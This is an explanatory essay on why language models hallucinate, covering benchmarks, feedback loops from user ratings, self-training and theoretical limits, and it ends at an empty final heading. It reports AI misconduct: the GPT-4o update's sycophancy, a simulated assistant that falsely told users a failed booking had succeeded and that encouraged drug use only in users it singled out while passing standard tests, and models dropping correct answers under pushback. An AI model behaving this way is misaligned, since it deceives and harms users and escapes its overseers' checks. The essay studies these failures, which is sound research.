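*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming. A second model generates two follow-up questions, and the chatbot must cite sources for its factual claims. An automatic judge finds each source, reads the full text when possible and checks whether it supports the claim. For programming, the judge checks for invented packages and functions instead.

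Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, at 30.2%, and GPT-5-nano without it had the highest, at 85.1%. On research questions, web search helped models find real sources much more than it helped them describe those sources correctly.

| Model | Claims with a wrong or missing source | Claims the source doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
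| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A user who checks only that the paper exists will miss this kind of error.

HalluHard doesn't measure confidence, and not every failure it counts is a confident error. A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, and a model might hedge a false claim. The judge also disagreed with human annotators about whether a source supported a claim in about 12% of decisions. The questions were deliberately hard, and the models date from 2025. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a lower failure rate than GPT-5 (58.8% compared with 71.8%), and the AA-Omniscience results suggest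 that some models have improved further since.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to see when they would decline to answer. The models declined more often for invented artworks and research papers than for obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that obscure real items leave a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. The Production Guild of Great Britain, which three chatbots failed to identify from its initials, may be an example.

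Results on everyday questions are more favourable. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects.

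The chatbots' errors were often of a kind that a confident tone would hide. Some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current. Others gave a single answer without mentioning that the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer may be right for most users but wrong for someone in Scotland, who gets no hint of doubt. The report used 22 questions, so it can show what kinds of errors occur but not how common they are. Full Fact has also found that the chatbot Grok misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

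The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, generated over 22,000 questions and answers from the government website gov.uk and used them to measure how accurate 11 models were and how often they abstained. Every model's answers varied widely in quality, with a long tail of poor ones. According to the ODI, showing the models examples to follow made their answers shorter but less accurate.

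## When the pressures form a loop in a deployed product

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. One likely cause was a new reward based on users' clicks. User approval, training and testing all failed together, but the episode fell well short of a loop that runs for many rounds.

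### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them into one updated model. The sycophantic update combined changes to how user feedback, memory and fresher data were used, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI says these clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

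A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one unit below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it two units above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, flattery scores 0.4 units lower overall and training makes it rarer. At 60% of the weight, flattery scores 0.2 units higher and training makes it more common. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

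Pre-release tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up clicks, which the new reward had trained the model to earn, so the good result was weak evidence that the model had improved. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk. It tested for hallucinations, but mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

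OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it had seen the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the fuller account, it said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, take testers' impressions more seriously, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

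OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements with it. It didn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that reward. Neither account contains a claim that the model got more facts wrong, and a model can praise a reckless plan without stating anything false.

The update completed at most one cycle of a feedback loop. Reactions to earlier versions of ChatGPT helped train the update, but OpenAI doesn't describe training a later model on reactions to the flattering version.

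### The evidence for each link

For a loop to keep making confident errors more common, a model's answers must draw favourable reactions, developers must train on those reactions, and the training must change the answers. Tests must then fail to stop the change, and the new answers must affect the next round of reactions.

The experiments on trust showed that people often accept confident errors they can't spot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines which messages users of Meta's chatbot reward. Users gave a heart emoji to only about 0.1% of messages, typically encouraging ones, friendly farewells and factual answers that seemed correct. A false answer that seems correct could also earn a heart. Developers have a commercial reason to want these reactions, because a 10-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with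 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

**Reactions become training data.** OpenAI and Meta both describe doing this, so there is little doubt about this step in the loop. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart reaction. The model separated messages with hearts from those without fairly well (AUROC 0.85) but was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

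**Training changes the answers.** Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a different weight on the heart reward, then randomly assigned users to them. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

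The model became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye more often, sometimes in reply to a greeting, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. This is strong evidence that users' reactions can change a model's behaviour, but the researchers didn't measure whether the model made more false statements.

An earlier simulation comes closer to confident errors. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had Llama 3 8B talk to simulated users, trained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process with the resulting model. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the model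 mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model often told them the booking had succeeded, a confident error that earned approval because they couldn't check it.

In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded being encouraged to do harmful things, such as use drugs. The model learned to recognise those users from details about them and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Larger Gemma 2 models also behaved more harmfully after training on simulated feedback.

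The simulated users were language models, and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful answers could earn approval. The results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people in which RLHF led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

**Tests fail to stop the change**, as happened with the GPT-4o update. In the simulation, the harmful models often scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ.

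Attempts to fix the problem could also hide it. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores without greatly reducing the harmful behaviour. When a second model removed bad conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped reporting false successes but started talking users out of booking.

**New answers affect the next reactions.** This link in the loop has the weakest evidence. New answers could change the conversations that developers train on, or they could change what users like. Some evidence supports the first possibility, mainly from a Meta product that went through many rounds. None of the user-feedback studies here tested whether people who get used to confident answers start to rate careful ones lower.

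### A product with fifteen versions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions and released the last eight to the public between mid-2024 and April 2025. After each release, the team collected new conversations and ratings, updated its reward models and trained the next version.

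An experiment by Nie and colleagues shows how old answers can shape new ones. They hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them directly, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. A confident tone could spread in the same way, although they didn't test that.

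A reward model trained on ratings up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of annotators' choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch. Some of the drop is normal, because reward models do better on data like their training data. The conversations and candidate answers may also have changed, so the drop doesn't show that annotators' preferences changed.

This kind of loop went wrong with version 12 of Meta's model. A reward model trained on user conversations scored it higher than the previous version 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. A measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%, after an 18.2% rise for version 11. The model had learned to score well on one reward model rather than to satisfy users. Meta then aimed to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and the next three versions did better.

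The team relied mainly on ratings by trained annotators and decided against using thumbs-up clicks as a direct reward. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final, concrete answer. Training a model to earn those clicks would therefore have encouraged it to answer at length when it should have asked what the user meant. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

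This feedback loop corrected several problems within a few versions, but the team could correct only what it measured. The twelve features it tracked across all versions included refusals, tone, emojis and repetitive wording, but not factual accuracy. A false answer that kept people chatting might therefore have counted as a success.

### What repeated rounds could do

In the earlier worked example, training at β = 1 multiplied the odds of a confident error by *e*, or about 2.7, and raised its share from 20% to about 40%. If each later round starts from the previous round's model and people react the same way, the share rises to 65% after the second round and 83% after the third.

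The first row of the table shows this case. In the second row, every round starts from the original model. In the last two rows, half of the training data in each round is a fixed set of reference answers.

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each round starts from the latest model | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| Each round starts from the original model | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
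| Half reference data, 20% of it confident errors | 20% | 30% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| Half reference data, none of it confident errors | 20% | 20% | 20% | 21% | 21% |

Three rounds in the first row have the same effect as one round with three times the training strength. Repetition is a problem because limiting how far the model moves in each round doesn't limit how far it moves in total. Returning to the original model does limit the total, but it discards any improvements from earlier rounds. Reference data works best if the reference answers are accurate.

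*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general version of this result for models that retrain on the outputs people choose. If people's preferences stay fixed, the process maximises the average reward, which favours accurate answers only if people reward them.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which users' tastes also change. Users pick their favourite outputs, the next model trains on those picks, and users then come to prefer whatever the new model tends to produce. In this setup, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely if there is no reference data, but with enough reference data the model and its users settle at the same point wherever they began.

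The proof that an output takes over applies only when that output already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces and users' tastes are already close to it. The proof about reference data relies on a very cautious bound, so it may require far more reference data than a real system would need. The researchers assume, rather than measure, that users' tastes drift towards the model's outputs. Their experiments with images and news text didn't concern factual errors.

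Raters can also stop the errors from becoming more common by noticing and rejecting them. The errors in this example win 73% of comparisons, so by the same reasoning as for the poetry paper, growth stops once about 32% of raters do this. If more do, training makes the errors rarer. The flattery in GPT-4o was obvious enough for OpenAI to act within days, but an invented finding from an obscure paper could last much longer.

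Expert ratings help for the same reason, if the experts check the facts and their ratings are weighted heavily enough. Rewards from a program that checks answers also help, but only on the kinds of questions it can check, as the rise in Tülu 3's confident errors on trivia showed.

### Models that train on model outputs

A model can also become more confident without any human reactions. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small Qwen model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own unchecked answers, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round, they tested the model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

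Accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but confidence rose. Among the fifth of answers the model was most confident in, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, which means roughly 24 errors in those 120 answers, up from 16.

The original model was already badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 96%, so the researchers first corrected its confidence and then applied the same correction to the later versions. With this correction, average confidence ended about 5 percentage points above accuracy. The rise is modest and comes from only one small model, but measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

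Training on one's own answers doesn't have to raise confidence. If a model gives one answer with 70% probability and another with 30%, fair samples contain the two in the same proportions, so on average they give training no reason to change the model. In symbols, where *p* is the probability of each answer and ∇ is the direction in which training would change the model,

average of ∇ log *p* = Σ *p* × ∇ log *p* = ∇ Σ *p* = ∇ 1 = 0

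Two common practices, both used in the experiment, upset this balance. The first was training on each sampled answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer. The second was truncated sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens. Whenever one token had at least 95% probability, the sampler chose it. This happened at 73% of steps at first and 90% after five rounds, so truncation became stronger as the model grew more confident.

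The table shows how much of the model's entropy, or spread of probability, remained from one round to the next on the answers it wrote for training.

| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling | 80% |
| Two passes, full sampling | 86% |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94% |
| One pass, full sampling | About 100% |

Changing both practices stopped the narrowing, although the researchers ran that combination only once. Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers left it underconfident. Keeping only the model's most confident answers made its overconfidence worse, also in a single run. A developer who uses confidence to filter training data could therefore strengthen the errors the filter is meant to remove.

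*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar rise in overconfidence with three common methods of self-improvement. Correcting the model's confidence afterwards removed much of the calibration error.

Self-training can improve a model when its answers are checked. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the products of chemical reactions. They trained it first on explanations from a larger model, Kimi K3, then on its own answers that a program had confirmed as correct, and finally on pairs of its correct and incorrect answers. The two rounds of self-training raised accuracy from 31.0% to 42.8%.

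Most of the gain came from answers the model could already find. When the researchers sampled nine answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose only from 63.8% to 67.9%. Concentrating on familiar answers was useful here because the program had checked them. The researchers didn't measure whether the model also became more confident in its remaining errors.

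The student model also picked up its teacher's style. Before training, it used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every answer. Only 11% of the teacher's explanations contained such phrases, and after training on them the student used the phrases in 13% of its answers. The teacher may have rarely hesitated because it had seen the correct product before writing each explanation, but its instructions to be concise could equally explain the style. Either way, the student learned to express few doubts about questions whose answers it couldn't see.

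### Pushback within a conversation

A shorter loop can occur inside a single conversation. The model answers, the user objects, and both messages become part of the text that shapes the next answer. The conversation doesn't change the model unless developers later train on it. If the model gives in to a mistaken objection and the user gives the new answer a thumbs-up, training on that rating will reward the model for giving in.

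Aneesh and colleagues tested this by telling the chemistry model that it had made a mistake, whether or not the answer was wrong. For comparison, they also asked it neutrally to review its answer.

| | After learning from the teacher | After training on its correct answers | After training on answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned: neutral review | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Correct answers abandoned: told wrong | 31% | 22% | 32% |
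| Wrong answers fixed: neutral review | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Wrong answers fixed: told wrong | 6% | 6% | 6% |

When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Changing some answers makes sense, because real users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. But at the final model's rates, objections would improve accuracy only if more than about 83% of them were to wrong answers.

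The accuracy the model lost under pushback rose from 3.7 to 9.2 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that later training made it more fragile. But the table shows that the first and last versions abandoned almost the same share of their correct answers. The loss seems to have grown because the last version had more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

Larger models can be just as unstable, and the wording of the objection matters. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and challenged every answer in two ways.

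| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": dropped / fixed | "You are wrong!": dropped / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

GPT-5.2 dropped more than half of its correct answers after being questioned, but fewer than a quarter after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 7% after being questioned and 71% after a flat contradiction. A test with only one kind of pushback could make either model look much steadier than it was. The study had no neutral follow-up, so some of the changes may have happened without any pressure. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models.

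Both experiments used a single objection. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes longer conversations in which researchers repeated false statements to seven older models. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting a false statement, so whether a user got the truth depended on when the conversation ended. Four corrected all their errors when the researchers gave them a second chance.

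## Limits on what a model can learn or compute

A model would still be unable to answer some questions even if raters caught every falsehood and tests rewarded admitting uncertainty, because rewards cannot supply a fact that the model has no way of working out. Statistical theorems describe this limit for facts that the training text mentions too rarely for a model to learn, and computability theorems describe it for sets of questions that no program can answer in full. Journalists and researchers have used both kinds of theorem to argue that hallucinations are inevitable, but they rest on different assumptions.

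### Using a text generator as a classifier

The statistical argument starts from the idea that a model can't reliably write true answers if it can't tell them from false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this exact by turning a text generator into a true-or-false classifier. If the model gives an answer a probability above 1 ÷ (number of wrong answers), the classifier labels the answer valid, and otherwise it labels it wrong. They test the classifier on a mixture, half of it valid answers from the training text and half wrong answers picked at random. The share it mislabels limits how accurate the model can be when it writes:

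error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap

The bound holds for any model, even if the training text contains no errors. The first correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and those answers' share of the training text.

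Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only error is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so the calibration gap is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

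The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts a wrong answer, the model generates that answer with a probability of more than 1/364, but the answer makes up only 1/728 of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects valid answers, a calibrated model must still give the rejected answers as much total probability as they have in the training text. The few valid ones can account for only a little of that total, because none is above the 1/364 threshold, so the rest goes to wrong answers.

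Pretraining tends to close the calibration gap. If the total probability a model gives to answers above the threshold is too high or too low, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will usually learn it.

### Facts that appear only once

To predict an error rate, the bound needs an estimate of how many facts the model can't have learned. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gets this estimate using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of three private individuals once each. Three of the ten mentions are singletons, meaning that the person's birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 30%. The chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is then also about 30%. This is because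 if one of the ten mentions were removed at random, there would be a 30% chance that the person's birthday no longer appeared in the text.

A model can't know the birthday of somebody new, but if the text normally gives a date at that point, a calibrated model gives one too. The result is a lower limit on errors:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − calibration gap

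Here *N* is the number of training examples, and the limit holds with at least 99% probability. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million examples and no calibration gap, the exact minimum is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With one million examples, the minimum is about 8% because the third term rises to nearly 12 percentage points.

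Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated model that nearly reaches the limit. It memorises every answer it has seen. For an unseen question, it abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the example with 100 million facts, it would get at most about 20.1% of questions wrong.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem of confident errors. People write those words when they don't know something themselves, which has little to do with what the model knows. A calibrated model learns how often people abstain on a question, but it still guesses the rest of the time.

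The prediction is rough in practice. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how errors relate to the singleton rate and to calibration. They found that the coefficients varied a lot between models and datasets, so they relied only on the general pattern. The rate also applies only when people ask about subjects in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Users would see fewer errors if they asked mostly about celebrities, and more if they asked about their neighbours.

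### What the singleton rate leaves out

Models make some errors about facts that appear many times in their training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that authors, publishers and universities usually mention a publication repeatedly, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet chatbots have often invented references, possibly because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The singleton rate is also unlikely to explain why Qwen3 8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, since its training text almost certainly mentions Regina many times.

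The general bound also applies when a model fails to separate true answers from false ones for reasons other than missing data. When OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model reads text in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used a better method, spelling the word out first, and found the single D.

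The bound also predicts error much better than it predicts confidence. In the simple calibrated model, each wrong birthday has a probability of 1/365, or about 0.3%, far below the 95% that Huang and colleagues required for a confident error. The answer would sound sure only because people usually state dates without hedging. If asked again, the model would probably give another date, just as an open-source model gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

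In the Tülu 3 measurements, the pretrained model made many errors but very few confident ones. The singleton bound can help explain those errors, but it doesn't explain why confident errors rose so steeply after post-training.

### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

Suppose the training text always gives a date for a birthday, but later training has taught the model to write "I don't know" about everyone it hasn't read about. "I don't know" counts as valid in this theorem, so the model makes no errors on those people. The classifier still rejects the true date, so twice the misclassification rate is still 1. But the model now gives all its probability to a reply that the training text never uses for birthdays, so the calibration gap is also 1. The lower limit on the error rate falls below zero, so the theorem allows any error rate.

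Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", where calibration means matching how often answers appear in the training text. A model that abstains on unknown birthdays no longer matches those frequencies, but it can still be right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The overconfidence that researchers measured after post-training is a different and more harmful kind of miscalibration.

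OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives an extreme example of a model that never hallucinates. The model looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It would be of little use as a chatbot, but it proves that a system can have large gaps in its knowledge without stating falsehoods.

The same applies to questions whose answers are too hard to compute. Even an extremely capable model may have no practical way to decrypt a well-encrypted message. If asked what the message says, it is then unlikely to answer correctly, but it can still respond that it can't decrypt the message.

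### A world that contradicts every model

The computability argument concerns what any program can compute, however much training data it has. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. They construct a table with a row for each model and a column for each possible question, then define the correct answers so that every model gets at least one wrong.

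| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | **No** |
| Correct answer, by definition | No | No | Yes |

The correct answer to each question is the opposite of the bold one above it, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The full table is infinite, and every model in it is wrong on the question with the same number. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because the bold answers form a diagonal line.

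Neither more training nor a larger model helps, because the list already includes larger models and every stage of each model's training. The argument works for any list of models that a program can generate, and Xu and colleagues say this includes all existing language models. For computable models in general, they prove the weaker result that each model fails in some world, which may differ from model to model.

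The choice of correct answers can also make each model fail infinitely often. If questions have more than two possible answers, the correct answer to question 10 can differ from those of the first ten models, the correct answer to question 11 from those of the first eleven, and so on. Model 1 then gets every question wrong, and model 10 gets every question wrong from question 10 onwards.

The formal world in Xu and colleagues' proof has little in common with ours. Its correct answers depend on what the models on the list write, whereas the capital of Australia is Canberra whatever any model answers. They argue that their result carries over because the formal world is part of the real one. But the proof shows only that the models answer some questions wrongly under some set of correct answers, not that people ever ask those questions.

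Their examples of hard problems are more convincing. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. At 20 letters there are more than a million strings, and each further letter doubles the number, so a model whose running time grows much more slowly will eventually fail. Another is to decide whether one statement in first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. These limits can matter because people do ask chatbots about mathematics and logic, but the examples don't show how often they matter.

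### Whether "I don't know" counts as an error

Xu and colleagues formally define a hallucination as any output other than the one correct answer. "I don't know" therefore counts as a hallucination unless it is the correct answer. A model that always abstained would hallucinate by this definition, even though it would never state a falsehood about the question.

Their discussion is more lenient. They write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and they apply the argument to "useful" models, which eventually answer a question that wasn't in their training data. Once a model gives such an answer, one can define a world in which it is wrong. The argument is correct, but it shows only that an unchecked answer could be false.

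Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, studies systems that can answer yes, no or "abstain", and counts only a wrong yes or no as a hallucination. A system can avoid all hallucinations by always abstaining, so the useful question is how much it can answer without hallucinating.

Suppose a program must answer yes to every arithmetic statement that the axioms prove and no to every one they refute, and may abstain on the rest. Imamura shows that no program can do this perfectly if it must always either answer or abstain. If one could, the statements it answered yes to would form a set whose membership a program can decide, containing every provable statement and no refutable one. Logicians proved long ago that no such set exists for a consistent system of axioms with enough arithmetic. The program must therefore make an error or abstain on some statement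 that the axioms settle.

The obstacle depends on requiring the program to always reply. A program allowed to run forever could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answer as soon as it found either. It would never be wrong, and it would settle every statement that the axioms settle, but it would never stop on the others. The obstacle also disappears in simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can in principle settle every statement.

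A model that can abstain can reduce otherwise unavoidable errors by answering fewer questions. Imamura adds that his theorem doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate, and that feedback loops may increase hallucination even where computability isn't the obstacle.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains the errors users see. They prove a stronger version, in which a single set of acceptable answers makes every possible model fail on infinitely many questions, but these may be questions that people almost never ask.

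In an example from Suzuki's slides, someone picks 0 half of the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. The total probability of all numbers from 20 upwards is (½)²⁰, or less than one in a million. If the numbers stand for questions, a model that is wrong on every question from 20 upwards makes infinitely many different errors, but a user would see one of them less than once per million questions.

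Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone likes. Their proof uses a "rote memorizer", which stores the training answers and returns an empty reply to any other question. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data the memorizer will have stored answers to nearly every question users ask.

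To cover questions of 20 characters, the proof needs more examples than there are possible strings of that length, which is about 4 × 10²⁸ with 26 letters and a space. It assumes that knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. Real language is full of patterns, and Suzuki and colleagues don't claim that real models need so much data. They set out to show that the diagonal argument doesn't rule out a low error rate, and even an impractical method is enough to show this.

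The result also requires every training answer to be acceptable and users' questions to occur in the same proportions as in the training data. Under those conditions, the singleton rate would also fall towards zero as the data grew, so the result is compatible with the statistical bound. A model trained on finite text can still make many errors on rare facts.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies how often a learner makes errors when it sees examples from an unknown formal language and must produce new ones. In some cases the learner can't avoid making infinitely many errors but can bring the share of errors toward zero. In others, no method can guarantee an error rate below 100%. Both results concern specially constructed collections of languages, so they don't predict how often a chatbot will make factual errors.

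### Retrieval as an escape

A model that looks up answers can use information beyond its training. Xu and colleagues say their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to systems that retrieve outside knowledge. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the AAAI conference, goes further and describes retrieval as an "absolute escape" from hallucination.

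The proof treats the outside source as an oracle, an idealised device that answers any question, and defines the truth as whatever the oracle returns. For each ordinary model, the proof uses a question about the model's own output and sets the oracle's answer to contradict the model's, so the model is wrong. A model that copies the oracle is always right under this definition.

The theorem is valid, but it follows almost directly from the definition. A real database can be out of date, incomplete or wrong, and a model can misread it. A model and the fixed database it searches also form one larger program, and one can use the diagonal argument to define a world in which that program fails too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar point about using a second language model to catch the first one's errors, since the second model is also on the argument's list of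 models.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the difference between retrieval and an oracle. They gave Mistral 7B a collection of invented scientific facts, such as the claim that the element "Aurorium" is a superconductor at room temperature. With clean data, the model answered about 98.6% of the questions correctly by looking up the answers. With errors in 15% of the data, accuracy fell to 76.5%. A version that also trained on frequently requested facts scored 96.5% with clean data and 92.3% with the errors.

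Retrieval is still one of the more practical ways to deal with rare facts. A model doesn't need to memorise an obscure birthday if it can find a reliable record of it. But search can't settle a question that nobody has answered. Models can also misuse what they find. In the HalluHard tests, GPT-5.2 often cited real sources that didn't support its claims.

Wang and colleagues treat refusal inconsistently. They count silence or refusal as failing the task when they introduce the diagonal argument, but later recommend that a model abstain when a task exceeds its abilities. A refusal can be unhelpful and still be the best available reply, but it isn't a confident error.

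### How the limits differ from training pressures

The table compares the two limits with preference training and right-or-wrong scoring.

| | Gives a rate on questions people ask? | Depends on the reward? | Predicts confidence as well as error? | Would a changed score remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton bound | Roughly, if the questions resemble the training text | Yes, it relies on calibration from next-word prediction | Only a sure tone, with low internal probability | It could remove the guess, but not the gap in knowledge |
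| Diagonal argument | No | No | No | No |
| Preference training | Only with data on what raters prefer | Yes | Yes, if raters favour sure answers | Yes, if the new score catches false answers |
| Right-or-wrong scoring | No, but it predicts more guessing where guesses often succeed | Yes | It predicts answering, but not a sure tone | It would remove the reason to guess |

The singleton bound and right-or-wrong scoring together help explain why models guess. Guessing unknown birthdays earns so few points that right-or-wrong scoring gives very little reason to start. But a pretrained model already guesses, and the score gives developers no reason to stop it, whereas a penalty for errors would.

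Changing how a model is scored can teach it to admit that it doesn't know someone's birthday, but it can get the birthday only from new data or a search tool.

Neither theorem describes a feedback loop, because both assume that the model's answers don't change the data or the truth. But a loop could make the statistical problem worse. The singleton bound assumes that the training text contains no errors. If a chatbot invented a birthday and several websites copied it, the next model's training text could contain the false date many times. The date would no longer be a singleton, so the singleton rate might fall even as the model learned a falsehood. The model might also state the date with high internal confidence, because the text would support it as strongly as it supports many true facts.

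### What "inevitable" can mean

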